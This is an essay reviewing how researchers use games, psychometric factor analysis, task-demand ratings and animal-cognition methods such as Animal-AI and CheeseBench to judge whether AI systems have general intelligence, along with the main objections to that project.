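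For eight of the models, the researchers compared the game rankings with rankings on 20 other tests. Rankings at Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, correlated with those in mathematics and coding. Rankings at Ace Attorney correlated with those on a language test. The researchers then tried to predict the ranking at each game from five kinds of ability: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.86 for Candy Crush, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros and 0.25 for 2048.

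The high figures are less impressive than they look, because the formula for each game has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models, which made a close fit fairly easy to get. The failures are probably more informative, although Super Mario Bros scores varied a lot from run to run.

In the first tests on Ace Attorney, the models that did best were those whose output most resembled transcripts that fans had posted online. That correlation disappeared when the researchers disguised the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason. The researchers might have concluded from the first scores alone that the models reasoned well about evidence, when some were partly remembering the plot.

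### Rating the tasks instead

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates what each question demands on 18 scales instead of using factors. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, several fields of knowledge, and other features that make a question harder, such as its length. On each scale, 0 means no demand and 5 or more means a very high one. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

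A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers estimate this from how success falls as that demand rises, leaving out questions that demand even more of some other ability. The result is a profile of 18 numbers in the same units as the demands. In a four-scale example from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

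The profiles explain why a model can score very differently on two tests of the same subject. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek got 90.5% on one mathematics test and 13.3% on another. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions on the first test require 2 or less on these scales, while those on the second require around 4 and sometimes 5, so the two scores are consistent with a single level of ability. Zhou and colleagues also found that none of the 20 tests measured everything its designers claimed and nothing else.

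The ratings can also predict success on individual questions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor based on the ratings identified which was which about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On entire tests that it had never seen, it was still right about 75% of the time, and it did better than predictors trained on the text of the questions.

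In a related approach, called measurement layouts, experts model how the features of a task, such as how far away a goal is or how long it stays hidden, combine with an agent's abilities to determine success. They then use the model to infer the agent's abilities from its results. This can suit games well, because testers can often vary such features one at a time. The drawback, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that experts have to design each model by hand and label the test items.

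Ying et al. and Plomecka et al. also had people rate the demands of games, but they used the ratings to group or weight the scores. A profile like that of Zhou et al. would also predict how an agent will do at a game it hasn't played. The 18 scales aren't yet suited to this because they apply to text questions and don't properly cover abilities such as navigation.

### A factor depends on who takes the test

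Factor analysis studies differences between agents, so if every agent in a group has an excellent memory, memory won't appear as a factor, however much the games depend on it. Conversely, if a group combines ten models that fail nearly everything with ten that pass nearly everything, any two tests will correlate strongly across the group, even if the scores are unrelated among the ten strong models. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* concludes that such results hold only for the models and data used to produce them.

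This is also true of people, but psychologists can draw a random sample from a human population that changes slowly. There is no obvious population of AI models to sample. A list of published models includes many that are closely related, mixes old versions with new ones, and depends on what companies chose to release. The Atari results had the same problem, because many of the 40 methods were variants of DQN.

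One reply is to fix the scale. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend estimating the games' difficulty and discrimination once, using those values to rate later agents, and updating them when the agents have changed a great deal. Scores then stay comparable from year to year, though the first group of agents still determines the scale. Demand ratings are a more complete answer because a model's profile doesn't change when other models join or leave. The profile still depends on the people who chose the 18 scales and wrote the descriptions of each level.

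### Size as a common cause

Larger models tend to do better at most things, and that alone could make scores on different tests correlate. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.7 with model size and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The figure of 0.7 is realistic, since Burnell and colleagues found that correlation between their comprehension factor and the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker link, with size accounting for 25% of the variation in their general factor.

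A defender of this view can answer that size and general ability aren't competing explanations, because making a model larger may give it more general ability. But a larger model may instead acquire many separate skills, and a table of correlations would look the same in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's scores on the knowledge scales depend mostly on its size. Training a model to reason step by step instead raises its scores for quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, for understanding other minds. If two changes to a model improve different abilities, at least two traits lie behind the scores. Either trait could still be quite general, since reasoning training improved several abilities at once.

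### The same game in people and machines

Even a perfect correlation between game scores and intelligence in people wouldn't show that games measure intelligence in machines. The indifference of the indicator, the principle that any mentally demanding test can measure general ability, is a generalisation about human minds. Deep Blue is an exception because it played chess at world-champion level without having general ability.

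Some researchers accept this and make a weaker claim. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". On that reading, a factor summarizes which scores are correlated, and names such as "reasoning" are only labels. Zhou and colleagues claim more, but they leave out human traits that they think are uninformative about machines, such as working memory and processing speed.

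Anyone who claims that a general trait lies behind the scores has to collect the evidence again for machines, and the obvious test is prediction. If a set of games measures a general trait, an agent's ability on those games should predict how well it plays very different games, including ones its developers didn't prepare for. Zhou and colleagues have passed a version of this test with written questions. Hu and colleagues tried something easier, fitting a formula to game results they already had, but the formula still ranked the models incorrectly at 2048.

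## The view that tests should be borrowed from animal psychology

In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should test artificial agents the way comparative psychologists test animals. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species think and learn, choose one ability, such as remembering where food is, and build a task that an animal should be able to solve only by using it. This is the reverse of factor analysis, which infers abilities from a table of scores.

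Proponents of this view object mainly that nobody designed chess, Go or the Atari games to test particular abilities. An agent that does badly at Montezuma's Revenge may have failed to recognise a key, to remember a room or to plan ahead, and its score doesn't show which. Developers can also usually train on the same game or on slight variations of it. Researchers tend to avoid tasks that look like toy problems, such as reaching into a transparent tube from the side, even when no machine can do them.

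Animal researchers also watch how a subject goes about a task. A rat that keeps returning to parts of a maze it has already emptied isn't showing much spatial memory, even if it finds all the food in the end.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes three principles behind a typical animal experiment. The animal must already have the basic abilities and motivation the task requires, such as moving around, recognising shapes and wanting food. Success must require the ability under study. And the experimenters must remove anything that would allow success without that ability, such as the smell of food in a maze.

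Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The simplest test is to roll food behind a wall and see whether the animal goes to look for it. If it does, it may understand that the food is still there. But it could also succeed by heading for the spot where it last saw the food, or by searching behind every wall it meets.

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) ruled out both shortcuts in an experiment with chicks a few days old. The chicks had imprinted on an object, so they wanted to stay near it. The experimenters briefly blocked each chick's view and hid the object, leaving two screens in the arena, one of them too small to conceal it. A chick could not find the object by going to where it had last seen it, and a chick that simply searched behind screens would have chosen the small one about half the time. The chicks tended to go to the screen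 that could hide the object.

A chick that always preferred larger screens would also have passed. Experimenters can rule out this shortcut by repeating the test with an object small enough to fit behind either screen. A chick that reasons about the object should then have little preference, while one that uses the shortcut will still choose the larger screen. Experimenters also vary the layout so that a memorised sequence of movements won't work, and they often count only an animal's first attempt, before it can learn the answer by trial and error.

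This search for shortcuts is based on a principle called Morgan's canon, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. If several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, a psychologist should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" mental faculties. The lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to link two events or to repeat an action that brought a reward.

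Many philosophers reject the canon as a general rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. It is often unclear what makes one faculty lower than another, and different kinds of simplicity can favour different explanations. For example, some researchers explain a range of experiments by supposing that chimpanzees understand what others see or want. Sceptics can explain each result by a simple learned rule about behaviour, but they need a new rule for every experiment, so the full set of rules is complicated.

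Morgan justified the canon by arguing that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer, not by appealing to simplicity. This argument doesn't apply to artificial agents, which have no such evolutionary history. They may still take shortcuts, though, because training reinforces whatever earns points, whether or not it involves the ability the designers had in mind. Asking in which new situations an agent's method would fail is more useful than asking whether the agent is "merely" associating, since in a broad sense all agents trained by rewards learn by association.

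### The Animal-AI Olympics

To apply these methods to machines, Crosby, Beyret and their colleagues built Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena with realistic physics. The agent is a ball that can roll forwards or backwards and turn. It sees the arena through a single camera and senses its own speed. Green and yellow balls serve as food, and red balls and red areas of floor end the episode with a penalty. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and movable boxes to recreate many animal experiments.

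In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, about 60 teams spent four months training agents for 300 tasks with three variations each. The teams could build any training arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the test tasks secret. After each submission, a team learned only how many tests its agent had passed. An agent passed by collecting enough reward within the time limit, which usually meant getting all the food it could.

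The organisers compared the entries with a simple hand-coded program that steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from danger-coloured ones. The table shows the share of tests passed by this program, by the average entry among those that beat it overall, and by the best entry in each category, as reported by Crosby and colleagues.

| Task | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
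| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Choosing between two visible options | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Going around an obstacle | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Mazes with several arms | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Finding food by elimination | 0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Waiting for a larger reward | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Object permanence | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
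| Comparing quantities | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Using tools | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Familiar tasks with new colours or surprises | 26.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |
| Tasks in which the lights go out | 28.9% | 40.5% | 57.8% |

The entries did worst on tasks that involve tools or hidden objects. Some narrower groups of tests were much easier than others. According to the Animal-AI Olympics website, three teams passed all nine tests based on a T-shaped maze, whereas the best score for escaping from an enclosure was 9 out of 18.

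The simple program's results are a useful check on the tests. The program can't count, yet it passed slightly more of the quantity tests than the average entry. More food usually fills more of the image, so steering towards food-coloured pixels is often enough to pass. A stricter test could put the larger group of food further away, where it takes up less of the image.

In the support and gravity tasks, the average entry did worse than the simple program. The organisers watched the agents play and found that many didn't recognise food in the upper half of their field of view, probably because they had trained mainly with food on the ground. These failures show that the agents lacked a basic ability that the task required but wasn't meant to test, so they reveal little about whether the agents understood gravity.

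The winning agent, Trrrrr, was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a small extra reward for moving upwards. The extra reward made it seek out ramps, which helped in some tasks. In an analysis of how much each agent's results varied between categories, only Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, counted as relatively general. The organisers later published all 900 tests, so they are no longer hidden.

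### Children in the same arena

For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues had children play 40 of the tasks online. After excluding children and agents that failed more than half of the four simplest tasks, they compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition entries. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food in the open and choosing between visible rewards, but the children were significantly better at each of the other eight levels of difficulty.

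The comparison was uneven. The children had twice as much time per task and could learn from one task to the next, but they had to read their speed from a display, while the agents received exact information about theirs. This advantage may explain why the two best agents beat the average child at some tasks in which the lights went out.

Voudouris and colleagues also looked for signs of shortcuts. The agents' scores on a simple navigation task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours, which is good evidence that they depended on details irrelevant to finding food. A second comparison, between two variants of a detour task that differed only in where the agent and the food were, is less convincing. The agents did significantly differently on one variant and not on the other, but the p-values (0.031 and 0.054) are close together and fall on either side of the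 usual threshold of 0.05.

The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, failed at different tasks. In one task, the agent could get more food by waiting for it to roll down a ramp. Ironbar waited and Trrrrr did not, but in a similar task where the lights went on and off, Trrrrr succeeded and ironbar failed. If either had a general ability to wait for a larger reward, it should have done well at both. In another task, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for food that had dropped out of sight. Its developer had rewarded it for climbing, which produced a habit that was useful only in some tasks.

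### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with three attempts at each. The models read a description of the arena and wrote short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees and move forward ten units". They passed some of the simplest tasks but almost none of the harder ones. The children did better than the models on every level, and the models never outperformed the ten best agents from the competition. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference on the three easiest levels.

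These models are now old, and even in 2024 the results were hard to interpret. A model saw only one picture after each script finished, so it could turn around without noticing food at its side. It also had to judge distances in advance and often narrowly missed the food, and it could write no more than 30 scripts per task. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than reasoning in some tasks. An animal experimenter would establish that the subject could move around reliably before drawing conclusions from its failure to find a hidden reward.

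A newer test avoids the steering problem by having models produce video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 video generators using a 300-question exam on object permanence and on whether solid objects behave as solid. Each model's relative rating is based on human judgements of its videos. The researchers also released 1.5 million training examples and a model trained on them, which they report is the best in its category. Training on material similar to the test is a sensible way to improve a video generator, but an animal psychologist would regard it as a flaw in the test. A model may also learn to draw a ball reappearing from behind a wall without being able to use that knowledge to find a hidden ball.

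### Language models and rodents

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic rodent experiments into text. The model sees a map or view made of keyboard characters, chooses to move forward, turn or stay, and receives rewards. It can keep up to 500 characters of notes, but nobody tells it the goal.

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 38.0% for random play and 78.9% for rodents. The rodents did not take this test, however. Bugaud estimated their figure from published learning curves, which often measured something other than success, such as distance swum or errors made. The estimates also describe animals at the end of several training sessions.

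The model's figure is also generous, because each task came in three visual formats and the score uses whichever one the model did best with on that task. With the standard overhead map alone, scores are about 5 to 15 percentage points lower. That would put Opus 4.7 between roughly 72% and 82%, so it may not have beaten the rodent estimate.

The text version of the water maze has a more basic flaw. In the original experiment, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, and on later trials it has to remember where the platform is relative to landmarks around the room. The text version marks the platform on the map with a symbol, so a simple program that finds the symbol and plots a route to it succeeds every time, without any spatial memory. Hiding the symbol would rule out this shortcut.

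In one task, the model has to move to another compartment when a signal warns of a penalty. Most leading commercial models succeeded in 10% to 40% of trials, but one small open model reached 95%, and a simple learning program that stores its experience in a table reached 100%. Bugaud suggests that the leading models may be more cautious about acting early. If so, their low scores reflect their caution under uncertainty more than a failure to learn that the signal predicts a penalty. Animal researchers face the same problem interpreting results when a frightened animal refuses to move.

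### Is there a general factor in animals?

Researchers have looked for a general factor in the scores of individual animals, as they have in people's. In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the research and concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. They cautioned that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor was general intelligence.

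Such a factor could have other explanations. An animal that is hungry, bold and relaxed in the laboratory will probably do better at almost any task with a food reward. Beyret and colleagues list personality and motivation among the things experimenters must control for or include in their statistical analysis.

Variation between species seems to be evidence against a single general ability. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition*, chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly skilled in one area but poor in others where researchers had expected them to be skilled too. Bräuer and Uomini argue that each species has a set of skills suited to its physical and social environment.

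The two findings are compatible because one compares individuals and the other compares species. Dogs that are good at following a pointing finger might also be better than other dogs at finding their way around a fence, even though dogs in general are poor at using tools. A factor found within one species therefore doesn't provide a scale for ranking different species.

### How far the comparison can go

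Animal researchers mostly avoid ranking species by intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that they tend to ask more specific questions than which animals are smarter, and that many are more interested in how well an animal has evolved to thrive in its environment. A task that suits one species can be unfair to another. Dogs rely heavily on smell, for example, so a test that provides only visual information may underestimate them.

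Even people can fail a task because of the body they have to use. The children in the Animal-AI study did poorly at using a hook-shaped object to get food out of a danger zone, although human infants can solve a similar problem with a real string at about 42 weeks. In the simulation, the player couldn't pull anything, and the hook was too big to see all at once. So if an agent fails this task, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't understand how one object can move another.

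Language models raise further problems. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's training history, instructions, tools and memory can all change its apparent psychological profile. Models also have an advantage over rats because they can read. The instructions in CheeseBench begin by telling the model that it is in a behavioural experiment, and advise it to repeat what brings rewards and to keep track of its position. A model may well have read about the water maze or the radial maze during training and recognise the set-up.

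The comparison can also easily be unfair to the non-human side. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals by an exaggerated idea of human ability. Researchers have been impressed by birds that bend wire into hooks, for example, and this is harder for people than it seems. Children don't reliably do it unprompted until they are 8 to 10 years old. Some experiments test whether an animal understands a trap by seeing whether it ignores one that can't work, but human adults sometimes avoid such traps too.

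Buckner's criticism applies equally to critics who dismiss a machine's success because it used a shortcut, without checking whether humans use the same one. The best remedy is to give the tests and their control conditions to humans too. Voudouris and colleagues did this partly to find out whether the Animal-AI tasks were as easy for humans as the designers had assumed. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible, but the average child did poorly on several.

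### When two agents solve a task in the same way

Equal scores don't show that two agents use the same method. In the comparison with children, the agents ironbar and Trrrrr had almost identical totals, and both ranked at the 22nd percentile overall. But ironbar was at the 97th percentile for fetching food and the 1st for coping with unfamiliar colours and shapes, while Trrrrr was at the 46th and 18th.

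Better evidence comes from changing the task and seeing whether both agents are affected in the same way. Hughes and Blight (1999) trained fish to collect food from a maze with eight arms. When there were landmarks, the fish seemed to remember which arms they had visited. Without landmarks, they followed a routine, such as always entering the third arm along, which leads to all eight arms without repeating any. Both methods work, so the number of arms visited doesn't distinguish them. But when the experimenters interrupted the fish, only those without landmarks did worse, presumably because they lost their place in the routine.

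The same approach could be used to compare a language model with a rat. Claude Opus 4.7 solved CheeseBench's version of the eight-armed maze in every trial, but it could write down where it had been. An experimenter could erase its notes halfway through, lengthen the delay between choices, or move the landmarks, and compare its errors with those of rats under similar conditions. If a long delay makes rats forget the arms they visited first but has no effect on the model, the two probably remember in different ways. If many such changes produce the same pattern of errors in both, it becomes more plausible that they share a method, though two different mechanisms could behave alike in every condition tested.

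Researchers who work with artificial agents have one advantage here, because they can build agents whose abilities they already know. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a study of object permanence that draws on a collection of more than 13,000 tests in the Animal-AI arena. Some of the agents have object permanence but fail certain tests because of another weakness. Others, called fraudsters, lack object permanence but behave in sophisticated ways that resemble it. If a method for inferring abilities from scores can't tell these two kinds of agent apart, it shouldn't be trusted with agents whose abilities are unknown.

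## The view that games cannot measure general intelligence

Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and the psychologists who study the general factor disagree about how to measure general intelligence, but they all assume that agents can have some broad ability worth measuring. Some researchers doubt this assumption, while others think such an ability may exist but that games are a poor way to detect it.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

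Suppose a player sees the first two symbols of a three-symbol sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, 110 comes up as often as 111, so a player who always expects the pattern to continue is right half the time, as is a player who always expects it to break.

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning and search in general. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. A program that looks for the highest point in a landscape by walking uphill would then do no better on average than one that walks downhill. The theorems also assume that only new cases count, so a program gets no credit for remembering an answer it has already seen.

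In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for intelligence tests. His environments are finite machines that never return to an earlier state, and all machines with the same number of states count equally. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a chess champion and a program that presses buttons at random both score 0.5.

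These assumptions don't describe the real world. If they did, general ability would be impossible. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss exactly which sets of equally likely problems the theorem covers. Roughly speaking, for the theorem to apply, a set that includes a maze must also include every version of that maze with the rewards for its routes rearranged. They conclude that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

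Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that nearly all possible data sets are noise. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But real data sets usually compress well because they contain regularities. Many of these are similar even in unrelated fields, so one learner can exploit them in all of those fields. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images, and neural networks designed for pictures still learned from them.

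This answers the claim that general ability is impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular agent has it. Wolpert warns that even though real problems aren't all equally likely, an algorithm is good only if it suits the ones that occur. Even then, its advantage over other algorithms may be small. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave simple problems more weight, much as Legg and Hutter do, and proved that some search methods then beat others at finding the best option. But they also proved that, under weak assumptions, no program can do much better than random search. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how general an agent can be in the real world.

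### Is human intelligence specialised?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues instead that even people don't have general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is far worse than an ordinary chess program, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

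Chollet gives further examples. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. If asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but hardly at all in four.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder, he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

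Both sides are partly right, but Hassabis's argument doesn't help much with testing, because testers have limited time and can't observe an ability that would take unlimited time to show. Chollet's answer is more practical. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies would be useless on Venus, but some people are still fitter than others across a wide range of sports, and a varied set of physical tests can measure this. On his account, generality is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of tasks.

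Goldfeder and colleagues regard "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction. But much of the disagreement is about the word "general". They want researchers to study how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and a set of unfamiliar games could help measure both. Their argument does count against treating human-level performance at human games as proof of unlimited generality.

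### Can a finite set of tasks stand for all tasks?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that tests of general ability in AI have the same flaw as a museum in a 1974 children's book. The museum, which the Muppet Grover visits, claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Any test is a finite collection of tasks that particular people put together for particular reasons, and adding more tasks doesn't make it cover everything.

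They focus on datasets and say little about games. One of their examples is GLUE, a set of language tasks meant to measure general language understanding. Its developers gathered about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded tasks that had licensing problems, had awkward formats or left too little room for improvement. They did not use a theory of language to decide which tasks to keep. Ying and colleagues chose games for the AI GameStore in a similar way, partly by how easily a language model could rewrite them.

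Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores across tasks. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat might require 99%. An average over the two tasks would hide this difference. An average over games has the same problem, since a 10% improvement may be trivial in one game and require a new ability in another.

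More recent evidence suggests that the problem is common. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the language-model tests they reviewed used any random sampling to choose their questions, while 27% relied at least partly on material that happened to be available. For example, if a test reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, its numbers will be easy to work with by hand, and the results won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

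*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* replies that researchers want to know about abilities, not benchmarks, and that many imperfect tests can together give a good estimate of an ability. This works if the tests have different faults. If each of 50 game suites is off by about 10 points in an unpredictable direction, their average will typically be off by about 1.4. But if none of the 50 includes a task that takes a month, the average won't show how well an agent does on such tasks.

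A better reply is that a test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't resemble. Intelligence tests for people contain few of the tasks that people do at school or work. As Chollet notes, psychologists justify these tests partly by showing that they predict things such as success at school. A game suite could be justified in the same way, however its designers chose the games. Raji and colleagues would still be right that the suite doesn't represent all tasks, but it could be a useful measure of ability at many of them. Its designers would have to show that scores on the suite predict performance on those tasks, which they couldn't do by inspecting the games.

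### Games as closed worlds

Much human work lacks the fixed rules and clear score of a game. A scientist has to decide which question is worth asking, which of countless facts might be relevant, and when the answer is good enough to publish. Years may pass before anyone knows whether these were good decisions.

This matters more if machines are better at one kind of work than the other. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think they are, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. In their own experiments, leading AI agents carried out research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

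METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in November. Models were still improving rapidly at some kinds of task, but they were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

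A plausible explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to provide when a computer can check a proof or run a program, and hard to provide when success is vague or slow to appear. Games readily provide this signal. If this explanation is right, games leave out part of human work and test the part on which machines are likely to improve fastest, so rising game scores will tend to exaggerate progress elsewhere.

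Games can be made less closed. ARC-AGI-3, for example, doesn't tell players the goal, and in Werewolf and bargaining games the result depends on how other players interpret what is said. But the designer has still decided in advance what winning means, and players never have to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

The evidence about open-ended work is also limited, because experts reject many papers by people too. The rejections would be stronger evidence if the experts had also judged papers that human researchers produced with similar time and resources. Verifiable work is neither small nor trivial as a category, since it includes much of mathematics and programming. A defender of games could therefore make the narrower claim that games measure how well an agent learns and plans once it has a goal. That ability is broad, but it is less than most people mean by general intelligence.

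### Moving standards or learning about the test

Schaul and colleagues' complaint about moving goalposts in chess also applies to arithmetic, memory and theorem proving, which people took as signs of intelligence until machines surpassed them. Sceptics can treat this history as evidence that the next game probably won't require general intelligence either, since every earlier game that seemed to require it turned out not to. Their opponents reply that no machine can ever qualify if the standard changes whenever one meets it.

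Whether a change of standard is fair depends on the reason for it. Deep Blue won at chess without most of the abilities on Newell's list, so people had a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of those abilities.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2, is a similar case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. OpenAI called it a step towards systems that can handle the complexity of the real world. But according to Chollet, when the public got access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. These are good reasons to think less of its victories, and they would have been whoever had won.

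Critics are harder to defend when they discount a result only because a machine achieved it, with no new evidence about how the machine works or what else it can do. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, has said that if he had seen today's models seven years ago, he would probably have called them artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he thinks they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. Those are specific requirements, and critics who hold them should be willing to say in advance what results would meet them.

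The history of game-playing programs is also weaker evidence about language models than it seems. People discounted Deep Blue largely because it could only play chess. That reason doesn't apply to a model that can play an unfamiliar game, write software and prove a theorem. There may be other reasons to discount its game scores, such as training on similar games, but they need separate evidence.

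### The model that solved a famous problem and scored 7.8%

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, every network that stays in one piece when any single link is cut contains a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

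In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI writes that the low score puzzled its researchers, and attributes much of it to the software that ran the test. The average human tester scored 48% by OpenAI's estimate, though hardly any of those testers could have solved the conjecture.

For a sceptic, this is close to a refutation. A test that ranks an ordinary person far above a system that can settle a famous open problem evidently isn't measuring what people value in intelligence. LeCun's supporters can add that they would expect this result if there is no general ability, only many separate ones.

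Chollet's supporters can reply that the test was never meant to measure achievement. A model may do brilliant work in mathematics, where it has had an enormous amount of training and can check its answers, and still be poor at working out an unfamiliar situation from scratch. On this view, the low score revealed a weakness that its success in mathematics had concealed. That is a reasonable answer, but if the test is supported whether or not its scores agree with outside achievements, no achievement could ever count against it. Its defenders therefore have to name something else that the score should predict.

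The two results are also measured differently. A model gets credit for solving a famous problem once, even if it fails at a hundred others, whereas ARC-AGI-3 averages over many games, so the same model can easily do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten Pokémon FireRed and completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the period covered by the model's training data, so the contrast isn't simply between games and mathematics. If one of those games had been the test, the result would not have seemed to conflict with the model's success in mathematics.

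A single striking case can't establish how game scores and other achievements are related across models, and neither can the general trend. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose enormously during 2026 while models also got better at mathematics, but any two things that improve over the same year will correlate, whether or not they depend on a common ability.

### What would decide the question

Psychologists would ask about the test's predictive validity, meaning how well its scores predict later performance at something else. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a roughly similar comparison, though not with games. It uses estimates of the longest task a model can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The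 tasks and the standards of success probably differed, which could account for part of the gap. A benchmark can exaggerate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly, so a study of games should check both the predicted level of performance and the ranking.

Such a study could begin by testing several dozen models from different developers on new, private games. The researchers would publish their predictions, then give the same models work unrelated to games. Some of this work, such as programming, should have answers that a computer can check. The rest should be open-ended, such as planning an experiment or advising a small business, and experts should judge the results without knowing which model or person produced them.

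The researchers would also need to know whether the games add anything to information that is easier to get. Suppose release dates and written test scores already account for 60% of the variation in the quality of models' work. Adding the game scores would hardly be worthwhile if it raised this to 61%, but a rise to 75% would show that the games measure something useful that the written tests don't.

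If scores on the games predict performance on both programming and the open-ended work, the objection that the games are closed worlds becomes much weaker. If they predict performance on programming but not on the open-ended work, Kapoor and colleagues' distinction matters more than the variety of the games. If they predict neither, it would be hard to keep calling the games tests of general intelligence, although the games might still measure a narrower kind of learning.

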